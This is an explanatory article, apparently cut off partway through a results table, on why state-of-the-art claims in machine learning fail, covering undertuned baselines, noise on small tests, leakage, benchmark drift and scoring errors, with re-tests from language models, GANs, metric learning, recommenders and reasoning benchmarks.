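# Overlooked baselines and retracted state-of-the-art claims in machine learning research

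## What a state-of-the-art claim asserts and how it can fail

Machine learning researchers develop programs that get better at a task by learning from examples. They measure progress mostly by comparing methods' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If a new method gets the highest score so far, its developers call it "state of the art" (SOTA). *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how this practice took hold in the 1980s through a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, and challenges sponsored by US government agencies. Most experimental papers now follow it.

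Later work has overturned many of these claims, for reasons that have little in common. Distinguishing these reasons requires some terminology.

### How a comparison works

Suppose a team wants a model that sorts texts by topic. The team collects texts with known topics and splits them into training, validation and test data. It trains the model on the training data, uses the validation data to choose between versions of the model, and keeps the test data for the final score, because a model can do well on texts it was trained on simply by memorizing them.

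Researchers have to choose some of a method's settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of the network or the speed at which it learns. Tuning means trying many values and keeping the best. The score also depends partly on chance, because a random number generator supplies the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed, and changing it will usually change the score slightly, even with the same method and data.

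The methods that the team compares its own against are the baselines. Invented results for such a contest, in per cent of texts sorted correctly on three test sets, might look like this:

| Method | News | Reviews | Emails | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (simple baseline) | 84.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 |
| Older network (previous best) | 90.0 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| New network | 89.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 | **87.0** |

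The 87.0 is printed in bold, and the abstract describes the new network's results as state of the art. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of how often experiments on language models are too small to detect a real difference, defined an improvement claim as one with both the bold type and this kind of wording. It counted 57 such claims in 14 papers on one language benchmark. In several other cases, the number in bold belonged to a new model that had done worse.

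Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of every method's score. An early one covered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual form. The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept this list on a personal website. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reprints the list as it stood in February 1999, with error rates from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network.

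*Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) lists four things that readers may expect from a state-of-the-art claim: a better mean score, a gap large enough to matter, wins on most of the tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the benchmark. Authors normally check only the mean. In the invented table, the new network has the better mean but loses on two of the three test sets, and without the emails the older network leads by 88.0 to 87.5. On real leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models that Oh examined lacked at least one of the four properties.

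The wording is common. Oh searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six major conferences from 2021 to 2025 for "state of the art" and its variants. The share passed 30% in 13 of the 30 conference-years, but ten of those were at CVPR (computer vision) and AAAI (artificial intelligence in general). At the other four conferences, the 2025 share was between 20% and 28%. Across all six, the share fell from 33% in 2021 to 29% in 2025, while the number of such abstracts rose from 2,863 to 5,974 because the conferences grew. The search counts uses of the phrase rather than claims of a state-of-the-art result, so it includes an abstract about defects in "state-of-the-art models" and misses one containing "the best performance to date".

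### Six ways to fail

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on evaluation practice in different areas of machine learning, from translation to recommender systems, and found the same faults recurring across fields. They sorted these faults using a distinction from evaluation theory. Internal validity is about whether the new method really did better on a particular benchmark, and external validity is about whether that result holds beyond the benchmark. They identified four kinds of problems with internal validity: differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overuse of the same test set, and inadequate baselines.

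Their scheme covers evaluation in general. Narrowing it to why state-of-the-art claims turn out to be wrong, and adding overlooked papers and dishonesty, gives six kinds of failure. All six can occur even when every evaluation uses the original benchmark.

A *weak baseline* is poorly tuned, run incorrectly, out of date or not the best available, which makes the new method look better than it is. For example, the team might have tried 200 combinations of settings for the new network but run the older one only once, with its default settings. With 200 tries, the older network might have reached 87.5. Liao and colleagues list eight areas of research in which a simple method, set up carefully, performed comparably to newer and more elaborate ones.

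A lead can also be *within the noise*, meaning no larger than the differences that chance alone produces. If five runs of the new network with different seeds give means from 85.8 to 87.3, and five runs of the older one give 85.5 to 87.1, a one-point lead between two single runs is poor evidence that the new one is better. Small test sets make this worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that one more right answer on a 30-question mathematics test adds over three percentage points. Researchers often don't check whether a lead could be due to chance. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found no report of seed effects in any of the papers it built on, one of which had ranked the language model RoBERTa above another, XLNet, by a margin of 0.008.

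*Missed prior work* is an earlier result that matched or beat the claimed one, but that the authors neither compared with nor cited. For example, a library science group might have reached 88.0 on the same three test sets two years before, in a journal that the network's authors never read. Every row of their table could then be correct and well tuned, but the earlier result would be missing from it.

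*Leakage* means that information from the test reaches the model before the test. If a third of the test emails are replies that quote training emails in full, the 86.0 in the email column partly measures memory. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists several less obvious routes: preparing the data with statistics from the whole dataset, including the test part; feeding the model an input derived from the answer; and training on later data to predict earlier data. When a language model's training text includes a benchmark's questions, researchers call the leakage contamination. Leakage can go unnoticed for years, even in popular datasets. Liao and colleagues cite a check of the image benchmark CIFAR-100 in which 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Without the duplicates, model performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

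*Benchmark drift* is a change over time in a benchmark's questions, answers, scoring software or exposure that makes scores from different dates incomparable. Suppose the maintainers of the email test set corrected several hundred wrong labels last year. The team scored the new network on the corrected version but copied the older network's 82.0 from its original paper. On the corrected labels, the older network gets 85.5, which raises its mean above 87. Differences in scoring software alone can also make scores incomparable. According to figures that Liao and colleagues collected, BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, can vary by as much as 1.8 points with settings that authors often leave unstated, while the top two systems on one translation leaderboard were 0.14 apart.

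The last way a claim can fail is *error or fraud in the result itself*, which makes the reported number wrong. For example, a bug can make the scoring script count blank answers as correct, or someone can type 86.0 where the log has 82.0. The ranking is wrong whether the false number was accidental or deliberate, but intent matters a great deal for what follows, such as a correction or a formal retraction by the publisher.

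One way to classify a case is to ask which correction would eliminate the reported lead. If tuning the older method more would eliminate it, that suggests a weak baseline, while if fixing a script would, that suggests an error. Sometimes more than one correction would be enough on its own.

### A case that fits several categories

*"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attracted wide attention with a method that classifies texts using very little computation. It replaces the neural network with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Two similar texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, so the compressed sizes can be used to measure how different two texts are. The method gives a new text the most common label among the labeled texts closest to it. According to the abstract, it beat BERT, a widely used neural language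 model, on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training data, four of them in languages with little available data.

In *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) re-examined the gzip experiments. The method mostly used the two nearest neighbours, which often disagree. When their labels tied, the scoring counted the answer as right if either label was correct. A real user could not break ties that way without already knowing the correct label. With random tie-breaking, gzip's mean accuracy over seven datasets fell from 0.820 to 0.730, and it lost its lead over BERT on the Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili news datasets, falling behind on all three. In a Filipino dataset, the test data appeared to be identical to the training data.

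The tie-breaking is a scoring error and also an extreme form of leakage, because the test answer helped pick the prediction. "Error in the result" seems the better label, since the fault was in the scoring code and the model had learned nothing improper. The Filipino duplicates are plain leakage. There was also a weak-baseline problem that no bug fix would have solved. Opitz tested the same nearest-neighbour procedure with a much simpler distance, based on the share of words that two texts have in common. It beat gzip on six of the seven datasets even under the flawed scoring, and by 1.4 points on average under the fair scoring. An ordinary linear classifier on word counts reached 0.878, almost level with BERT's 0.881. So even with correct scoring, there would have been little reason to credit compression.

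### Reproducible, fair, and general

The gzip claim was wrong even though its numbers could be reproduced. When Opitz recalculated them with the original tie-breaking, they came out close to the published ones.

People who argue about whether a result "holds up" are often asking different questions: whether someone can get the same numbers again, whether the comparison behind them was fair, or whether the gain carries over to other data. Researchers have used the word "reproducibility" for all three. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers on the subject by main concern. About 45% dealt with obtaining a result again (with the original code or new code), about 20% with how to decide which of two methods is better, and only 4% with whether a method works on new data.

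Reproducing a result exactly does not show that the comparison was fair. Anyone who runs the code behind the invented table with the same seed will get 87.0 and 86.0, but the older network will be no better tuned than before. Raff and colleagues give a real example from metric learning, where a model learns to place similar items close together. Researchers had changed several parts of the system at once, compared with the old baselines, and then credited the whole gain to their new idea. A fair comparison can also be impossible to reproduce because data was lost or a software library changed.

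The external half of Liao and colleagues' scheme concerns whether a gain carries over, and benchmark scores can mislead badly on this. In one of their examples, models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-ray images had learned to detect chest drains, which are used to treat the condition and appeared in most of the positive training images. With those images filtered out, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that matter to doctors. Few authors gather much evidence on whether their gains carry over. In a random sample of 103 benchmark papers from 2016 to 2021, Liao and colleagues found that over 65% used three datasets or fewer.

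A state-of-the-art claim ranks models, and a ranking found on one dataset has a fair chance of holding on another, even though the accuracy figures are specific to the dataset. *Datasets* describes an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the models that had done better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too.

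It is doubtful how far that comfort extends to language models. Moritz Hardt gives two reasons in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. First, image classifiers of the ImageNet period learned from the same training set, whereas language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A worse model may therefore rank higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Second, current benchmarks combine many tasks into a single ranking, which can be so unstable that adding a few weak models changes the order at the top. Hardt's remedy for the uneven preparation is to train every model briefly on the same task data before comparing them. He says the problem of combining many rankings into one has no perfect solution.

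## Baselines that were tuned less than the new method

Hardt's remedy is to give every language model the same preparation before a test. Unequal tuning causes a similar problem when methods are compared. Researchers often spend months tuning their own method, but may run the older methods in their table only once, with the code's default settings. A method with no real advantage can win this comparison, and the size of its lead can be calculated with simple probability.

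### How extra trials produce a lead

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of a randomly chosen setting follows the same normal distribution (a bell curve) for both, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, trying one setting gives the mean score, while trying several and keeping the best gives a higher score.

To see how much more, let Φ(x) be the probability that one setting scores less than x points above the mean. The best of n settings is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of this distribution is 2.25 points above the mean for 50 settings and 1.16 points for 5. The expected lead is the difference between the two methods' figures:

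| Settings tried for new method | Settings tried for baseline | Expected lead (points) | Chance that new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.25 | 98% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.09 | 91% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The last column can be worked out by counting. In the first row, all 51 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The new method has 50 of them, so its chance of having the highest score is 50/51.

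Equal tuning budgets remove the bias, but one method will still finish ahead by luck. The average gap is about 1.1 points when each method tries one setting, 0.75 when each tries five, and 0.5 when each tries fifty. A method also gains more from going from one setting to five than from five to fifty.

The 2.25 points can come from better settings or from lucky scores. Suppose true differences between settings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and chance, such as the random seed, adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.6. The total standard deviation is still 1 point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. True quality then accounts for 64% of the variance, so on average the winning setting is really 1.44 points better than the mean, and the other 0.81 points are luck. If the team retrains the model with new seeds, the 0.81 points disappear, but the 1.44 points remain and benefit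 anyone who uses the method with those settings. They still aren't a reason to prefer the new method, because 50 trials would have improved the baseline by as much. Only tuning the baseline can expose this part of the lead, since it persists in repeated runs.

Bad settings can make a model fail almost completely. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, ran seven neural recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, on three datasets. They ran each model once with arbitrary settings from the usual ranges and once after 10 to 50 rounds of tuning. On all three datasets, the lowest-scoring tuned model beat the highest-scoring untuned one. On a set of film ratings, those two models scored 0.100 and 0.071, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The model that scored 0.071 untuned reached 0.300 after tuning, the highest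 score of all. A paper could therefore have presented any of the seven as the new state of the art by tuning it and leaving the other six untuned as baselines. Arbitrary settings are probably worse than the defaults most researchers use, so the effect in published work may be smaller.

### What happened when researchers tuned the baselines

Researchers in document retrieval were complaining about weak baselines by 2009. Starting in 2017, large re-tests in four other fields included a proper hyperparameter search for the older methods.

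*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for language models. Language models at the time were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design, the LSTM, dates from 1997, and by 2016 the two newer designs had overtaken it on the Penn Treebank, a small text benchmark. The paper tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and the same limits on network size. The tuner adjusted six or seven settings and needed about 1,500 trials for the best LSTM. The scores are perplexities, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

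| Network | Best earlier result at similar size | After tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| Network designed by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last to first and improved far more than the other two, as one would expect if it had been tuned the least before. Melis and colleagues thought that the highway network gained so little because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, and they called such tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development". Tuning does not explain all of the 10.7 points, since the tuned LSTM had four layers and the earlier one had two.

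Melis and colleagues also checked for luck by retraining the winning settings with new seeds. Chance moved the scores by roughly 0.4, and the tuner's best runs had scored about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. Luck is therefore too small to explain the LSTM's leads of 3.9 and 1.4. On a third dataset, however, the three designs scored almost the same and slightly behind the published record, probably because they were trained for only about a tenth as long as the record holder. Melis and colleagues concluded that the three designs are closely matched.

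Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, soon made that contest irrelevant, but the same fault has appeared in research on how to train them. The usual optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, is AdamW. A series of papers reported alternatives that reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.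 That small advantage may still be worth having when a training run costs millions.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) make images by training two networks together, one that produces images and one that learns to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN in 2014, researchers proposed many variants, differing mainly in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them on four image datasets, using nearly the same architecture throughout. They tried 100 random settings for each variant on each dataset, then ran the best setting 50 more times with new seeds. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

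Lucic and colleagues also plotted the best score against the number of settings tried, which is the calculation above with real scores instead of the bell curve. A "bad" variant could beat a "good" one if more settings were tried for it, and with little tuning no comparison was statistically reliable. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the commonly used version of the original GAN.

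The study scored each model by the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The Wasserstein GAN, a variant from 2017, had a better average than the original GAN on all four datasets. The difference could be noise on handwritten digits and small photographs, but the Wasserstein GAN scored 21.5 against 26.5 on clothing and 41.3 against 55.0 on faces, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 3.3. A modified Wasserstein GAN was the best of the seven models on faces, at 30.0, and the worst on digits. These results undermined the idea of a single ranking, but the loss did matter, by an amount that depended heavily on the dataset.

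*StudioGAN* (2022) later rebuilt 30 existing GANs in one library and described practices that lead to unfair evaluation. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) aimed to provide a better starting point by combining a more stable loss with a modern architecture and dropping many of the ad hoc tricks in earlier GANs. The resulting model, R3GAN, was competitive with the best models of its size. Lucic and colleagues had warned that larger networks might reveal larger differences between methods. R3GAN suggests one way this can happen, since a loss that makes little difference in an old network may be what allows a newer one to train at all.

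In metric learning, weak baseline scores came mostly from copied numbers. New papers reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a single 2016 paper. That paper's version of the contrastive loss used only a small fraction of the image pairs available at each training step. Its version of the triplet loss, another classic method, set an important parameter to 1, when the best value is usually near 0.1. Most later authors cited the low scores without running the old methods themselves. Some also used a stronger network for their own method. On a benchmark of bird photographs, the network in one widely cited paper scored 48.7% before any metric learning, while the network its competitors had used scored 41.1%.

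Musgrave and colleagues gave 13 losses the same network and 50 rounds of tuning on each of three datasets, using only the training half of the data. They then averaged ten runs with the best settings. On the bird photographs, the 2006 loss found a correct match for 68.1% of the images, more than any of the newer losses. On cars it reached 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on shop products it reached 73.1%, against 76.2%. These gaps of three to four points are well outside the error margins, so the newer losses had brought some progress, but far less than a doubling.

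Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 study by Musgrave and colleagues on the same scale for newer losses. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) also describes the losses as performing about equally, but it uses the models that Musgrave and colleagues trained, so it does not independently confirm their result. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) introduces a new loss and re-runs several rivals with the same budget as the 2020 study, 50 rounds of tuning and ten final runs each, but it leaves a full re-test of recent losses to others.

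Recommender systems have had the most follow-up. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural methods for recommending a short list of items. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, which meant working code and at least one available dataset. They compared these seven with very simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, and gave each simple method 35 tuning trials. The simple methods often outperformed six of the seven neural methods.

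Results varied among the seven methods. One neural method lost to a baseline on every dataset, and on one of them that baseline was a list of the most popular items, identical for all users. Another had beaten every baseline by a wide margin on film ratings, but only with the paper's own split into training and test data. On new random splits, it did no better than the popularity list. A third, neural collaborative filtering, beat the simplest methods on film ratings but lost to a linear model from 2011. Other researchers were already using it as their state-of-the-art baseline, so their comparisons also relied on a weak baseline. The seventh method beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, but its lead over the linear model was at most 5% and depended on the measure.

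An extended version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), raised the count to 11 of 12 reproducible methods. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined newer models that try to infer what a user wants at the moment. The researchers could run the code for 5 of 13 papers, almost exactly the same share as in 2019, and tuned traditional methods beat all five. No older method is reliably the best, either. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) notes that when independent researchers compare recommenders, there is often no clear winner across datasets.

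RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. It accepted 2 that year and 22 in 2025. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the track and found that much of the growth came after the organizers began to admit tools, datasets and surveys. For 2026 the organizers dropped surveys and methodology papers and asked that re-tests include new findings. Said and Bellogín also note that the re-tests mostly use the same few datasets as the papers they check. They can correct a ranking on those datasets without showing whether the corrected ranking holds on others.

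### Incentives and intent

None of these re-tests shows that anyone weakened a baseline on purpose, and there are many ways to do it by accident. While developing a method, its inventors try many versions, and each attempt is an uncounted tuning trial. A paper that reports "50 settings for every method" may leave out several months of these trials. Shehzad and colleagues found researchers who had fixed the length of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent users and items) at 64 in every model "for a fair comparison". This can handicap some models, because the best length differs between them. Using the same settings for different optimizers can cause the same problem. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best value of one setting was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

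Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogued 44 practices that can undermine a reported result but fall short of outright fraud (they list fabrication only for completeness). Four of them concern the baseline directly:

| Practice | What happens | Could it be an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline nerfing | Authors tune the baselines less than their own method | Plausibly |
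| Runtime nerfing | Authors give the baselines worse settings when the models answer the test | Plausibly |
| Prompt nerfing | Authors put too little work into the baselines' prompts, the instructions that a language model receives | Plausibly |
| Baseline hacking | Authors choose weak baselines to compare with | No |

As an example of baseline hacking, they cite the launch of Claude 3 in 2024, when Anthropic compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. For runtime nerfing, they cite Google, which reported Gemini's score on a set of school mathematics problems after a majority vote over 32 answers, next to a GPT-4 Turbo score without the vote.

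The "No" in the last row is probably too strict. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe authors who compared a neural method only with other neural methods, and note that with so many new papers it is hard to know which baseline is strongest. A researcher can therefore choose a weak baseline out of ignorance. A researcher could also deliberately search for settings that make a rival method fail, but the finished table would look the same as if they had neglected to tune it.

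Papers seldom document enough to show whether the baselines were tuned. Shehzad and Jannach read 21 recommender papers from 2022 and found only two that reported the settings searched and chosen for every method and dataset. Six gave no information about how the baselines were set. Ten papers had shared code, but none of it included the baselines or the tuning. Shehzad and Jannach admit that their own earlier papers have similar gaps, and they don't claim that the 21 teams skipped the tuning.

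Publication usually requires the new method to win, and, as Leech and colleagues emphasize, the people who designed it also decide whether it has won. They have little incentive to tune the baseline, because that can only shrink the new method's lead, while the same time spent on the new method makes publication more likely. Companies also have marketing reasons to inflate results. Weak baselines can arise without dishonesty, since authors can simply stop working on the baseline once it has lost.

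Competitions offer one test of this explanation, because every competitor tunes their own entry. Jannach, Moreira and Oldridge observed in *Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?* (2020) that neural recommendation methods nearly always won in published papers but not in open competitions. That fits the incentive explanation, although competitions may also differ from academic benchmarks in their data and tasks.

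Leech and colleagues say that their catalogue proves only that these practices exist. They do not estimate how common or harmful the practices are.

### Can anyone tune a baseline fairly?

The most understandable defense of weak baselines is that tuning costs money. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs for models that were tiny even by the standards of the next few years. Nobody can afford to train a frontier language model 50 times to find its best settings, let alone do the same for each competing model.

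This argument justifies small tuning budgets, but not unequal ones. Giving each method five trials favors neither on average, although the result is noisier than with fifty. Neglected baselines also often take little compute to tune. The linear recommender that would have beaten all seven neural models in Shehzad and Jannach's experiment has only one setting to tune, and choosing a better learning rate was enough to improve AdamW by a factor of up to two. For large models, researchers can tune small versions and extrapolate, as Wen and colleagues did to reach 1.2 billion parameters. Extrapolation may fail at much larger sizes, where the honest course is to state how many trials each method received. Lucic and colleagues proposed reporting the best score as a function of the tuning budget, and Melis and colleagues suggested "leagues" with fixed amounts of computation.

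A harder objection is that nobody has defined a "best effort". *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) recommends at least 40 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. But giving every method the same number of trials doesn't tune them equally well, because a method with ten settings needs more trials than a method with one. According to *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), even a long search may cover too narrow a range or leave out an important setting, and it is no substitute for experience with the method. Conditions that look neutral can also favor one side. When Musgrave and colleagues processed 32 images at a time, one loss did noticeably worse than the rest on the bird photographs, but it caught up when the number was raised to 256.

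Even two careful re-tests can disagree. At about the same time as Wen and colleagues, Semenov and colleagues compared many of the same optimizers and ranked them differently. Wen and colleagues found that Muon clearly beat Mars, and Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of text processed per training step, which was at least 400,000 tokens (word pieces) in their experiments and 100,000 or fewer in the other team's most thoroughly tuned ones. The teams had different hardware, and each amount suited its team's machines. Both rankings may be right under their own conditions.

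So when the difference between two well-tuned methods is small, there may be no general answer to which is better. Large differences can be easier to judge. If outsiders with 35 trials and no special knowledge can tune a simple method to beat the new one, the original authors tuned it too little by any reasonable definition. If the outsiders fail, a better search might still succeed, so a re-test can show that a baseline was undertuned but not that it was tuned enough. The claimed doubling in metric learning could be judged without an exact definition of best effort.

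The remaining reply is that re-tests can be biased too. Whoever re-tests a claim can tune the simple baseline until it wins, and if they choose its settings by test score, part of its success will be luck. They also have an incentive to find problems, since a paper with "worrying" in its title attracts attention. Leech and colleagues mention that some papers debunking language models quietly used GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available.

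For the four classic re-tests, this objection has some force but does not change the main results. Melis and colleagues and Musgrave and colleagues chose their settings without using the test data. Lucic and colleagues used test images to pick the best version of each GAN, but they did so for all seven, which gives none of them an obvious advantage. Some of the original papers had the same problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found two neural recommender methods whose inventors had used the test data to decide when to stop training, and many metric-learning papers had no separate validation data.

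The recommender re-tests were also unbalanced. The simple methods got 35 to 50 new trials on each dataset, while the neural methods kept the settings their authors had published as best. Poor settings would put the neural methods at a disadvantage, and this happened in at least one case in the 2025 study. With its authors' settings, one model found 13.3% of the relevant items on a dataset of location check-ins, compared with 17.9% in the original paper. With settings from another team's search, it found 17.3%. A simple method based on random walks between users and items found 18.3%, more than the original paper had reported for the neural model.

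## Small leads and wrongly scored starting models

Even when the baseline is well tuned, a new method's lead may mean very little. It may come from a single dataset, or from two lucky answers on a short test. Several papers on reasoning in language models also made a more basic error, measuring their improvement from a starting score that was far too low.

### Leads that depend on one dataset

Oh uses three tests to check whether a better mean score reflects a broader lead. They need only the scores already in a paper's table. Let δᵢ be the new model's lead on task i out of k tasks, with a minus sign where it trails. Suppose the leads on five tasks are +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean lead is +1.2, so a leaderboard would rank the new model first. The tests are less favorable:

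| Test | Formula | Fails at or below | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | mean of the δᵢ ÷ their standard deviation | 0.2 | 1.2 ÷ 4.92 = 0.24 |
| Win rate | number of tasks with δᵢ > 0 ÷ k | 60% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Breakdown point | fewest tasks whose removal reverses the ranking ÷ k | 20% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |

The new model narrowly passes the effect-size test and fails the other two. Without the task where it leads by 10, it trails the older model by an average of 1. It would be more accurate to say that the new model is much better at one task and slightly worse at four.

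The breakdown test can't catch this problem in small comparisons. Removing one task out of four removes 25% of the tasks, so a comparison on fewer than five tasks never fails the test. The invented text classifier that led only because of the emails would pass, since it had three test sets. Most of the benchmark papers that Liao and colleagues sampled used three datasets or fewer.

Oh ran the tests on ten public leaderboards for language models, speech recognition, video generation and other fields. The tests covered every pair among the top models on each leaderboard (usually the top 20), for a total of 1,702 pairs. In about 52% of them, the higher-ranked model failed at least one test. The share was 39% on MMLU, a language-model exam with 57 subjects, and 75% on a forecasting leaderboard that used squared errors. The forecasting share fell to 62% with absolute errors, because squaring lets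 one badly predicted dataset dominate the mean. The share was below half on four of the ten leaderboards, including both of those for general language models.

Leads were least reliable near the top, where researchers make state-of-the-art claims. On MMLU, 53% of the pairs within the top ten failed, compared with 20% of those within the top sixty. Adding subjects didn't help. The share of pairs that failed was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57.

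The thresholds could be criticized as arbitrary. Oh replies that they are lenient, citing earlier work that recommends a win rate of 75% rather than 60%. Oh also states that the failure rate stays above 50% on every leaderboard even with looser thresholds, but a table in the same paper contradicts this. If a win rate just above 50% is enough to pass, the failure rate is below half on five of the ten leaderboards and 49% over all pairs. Whether more than half of comparisons fail therefore depends on the threshold, though at least a third fail on every leaderboard under either threshold.

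The pairs are also not published claims, and a low win rate may only mean that a benchmark combines very different skills. Oh proposes that authors write something like "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and does not want conferences to reject results that fail the tests.

### Noise on a short test

Oh's three tests do not check whether a lead is due to chance. A model that leads by 0.1 or 0.2 points on every task would pass all of them, although the lead might disappear in a second run. How large a lead must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance depends heavily on the number of questions.

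A popular test for reasoning models consists of the 30 questions from one year of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose a model can solve 30% of all questions of this kind and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its score then depends on which 30 questions the organizers chose, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The model would score below 22% or above 38% on roughly a third of such exams. With 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points.

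Seed variance is a separate source of error. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a question in one run and miss it in the next. Averaging over many runs removes most of this error, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few test questions.

Real scores contain error from both the variation between runs and the choice of questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a small model that averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that accuracy, the formula gives a total error of 8.3 points for a single run. Because variances add, the choice of questions accounts for √(8.3² − 4.8²), or nearly 7 points, and more runs would not reduce this part.

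When two models take the same exam, some of the error from the choice of questions cancels, because hard questions lower both scores. The remaining error still makes it less certain which model would do better on next year's exam.

### Reasoning models under equal conditions

AIME scores became important after OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) showed how much language models could gain from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the algorithm makes the correct solutions more likely. The older alternative, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the model to imitate solutions someone else wrote. Within months, many groups published reinforcement learning methods for small models, often with large gains on AIME.

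To measure how stable such scores are, Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each with different seeds. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, most on AIME and another competition test with 40 questions. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but in its main results the standard deviation on the 2024 AIME never exceeds 9. The 15 is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

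Hardware also affected scores. When the researchers ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changed scores by up to 15 points.

The researchers then scored more than 20 published models on six math benchmarks. They used the same software and the same type of rented machine throughout, but gave each model the prompt format and settings that suited it. The small tests got ten runs and the others three. These are some of the results, in per cent of questions solved:

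| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B** (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| with Open-RS1 training | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| with FastCuRL training | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| with DeepScaleR training | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| with LIMR training | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| with Oat-Zero training | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

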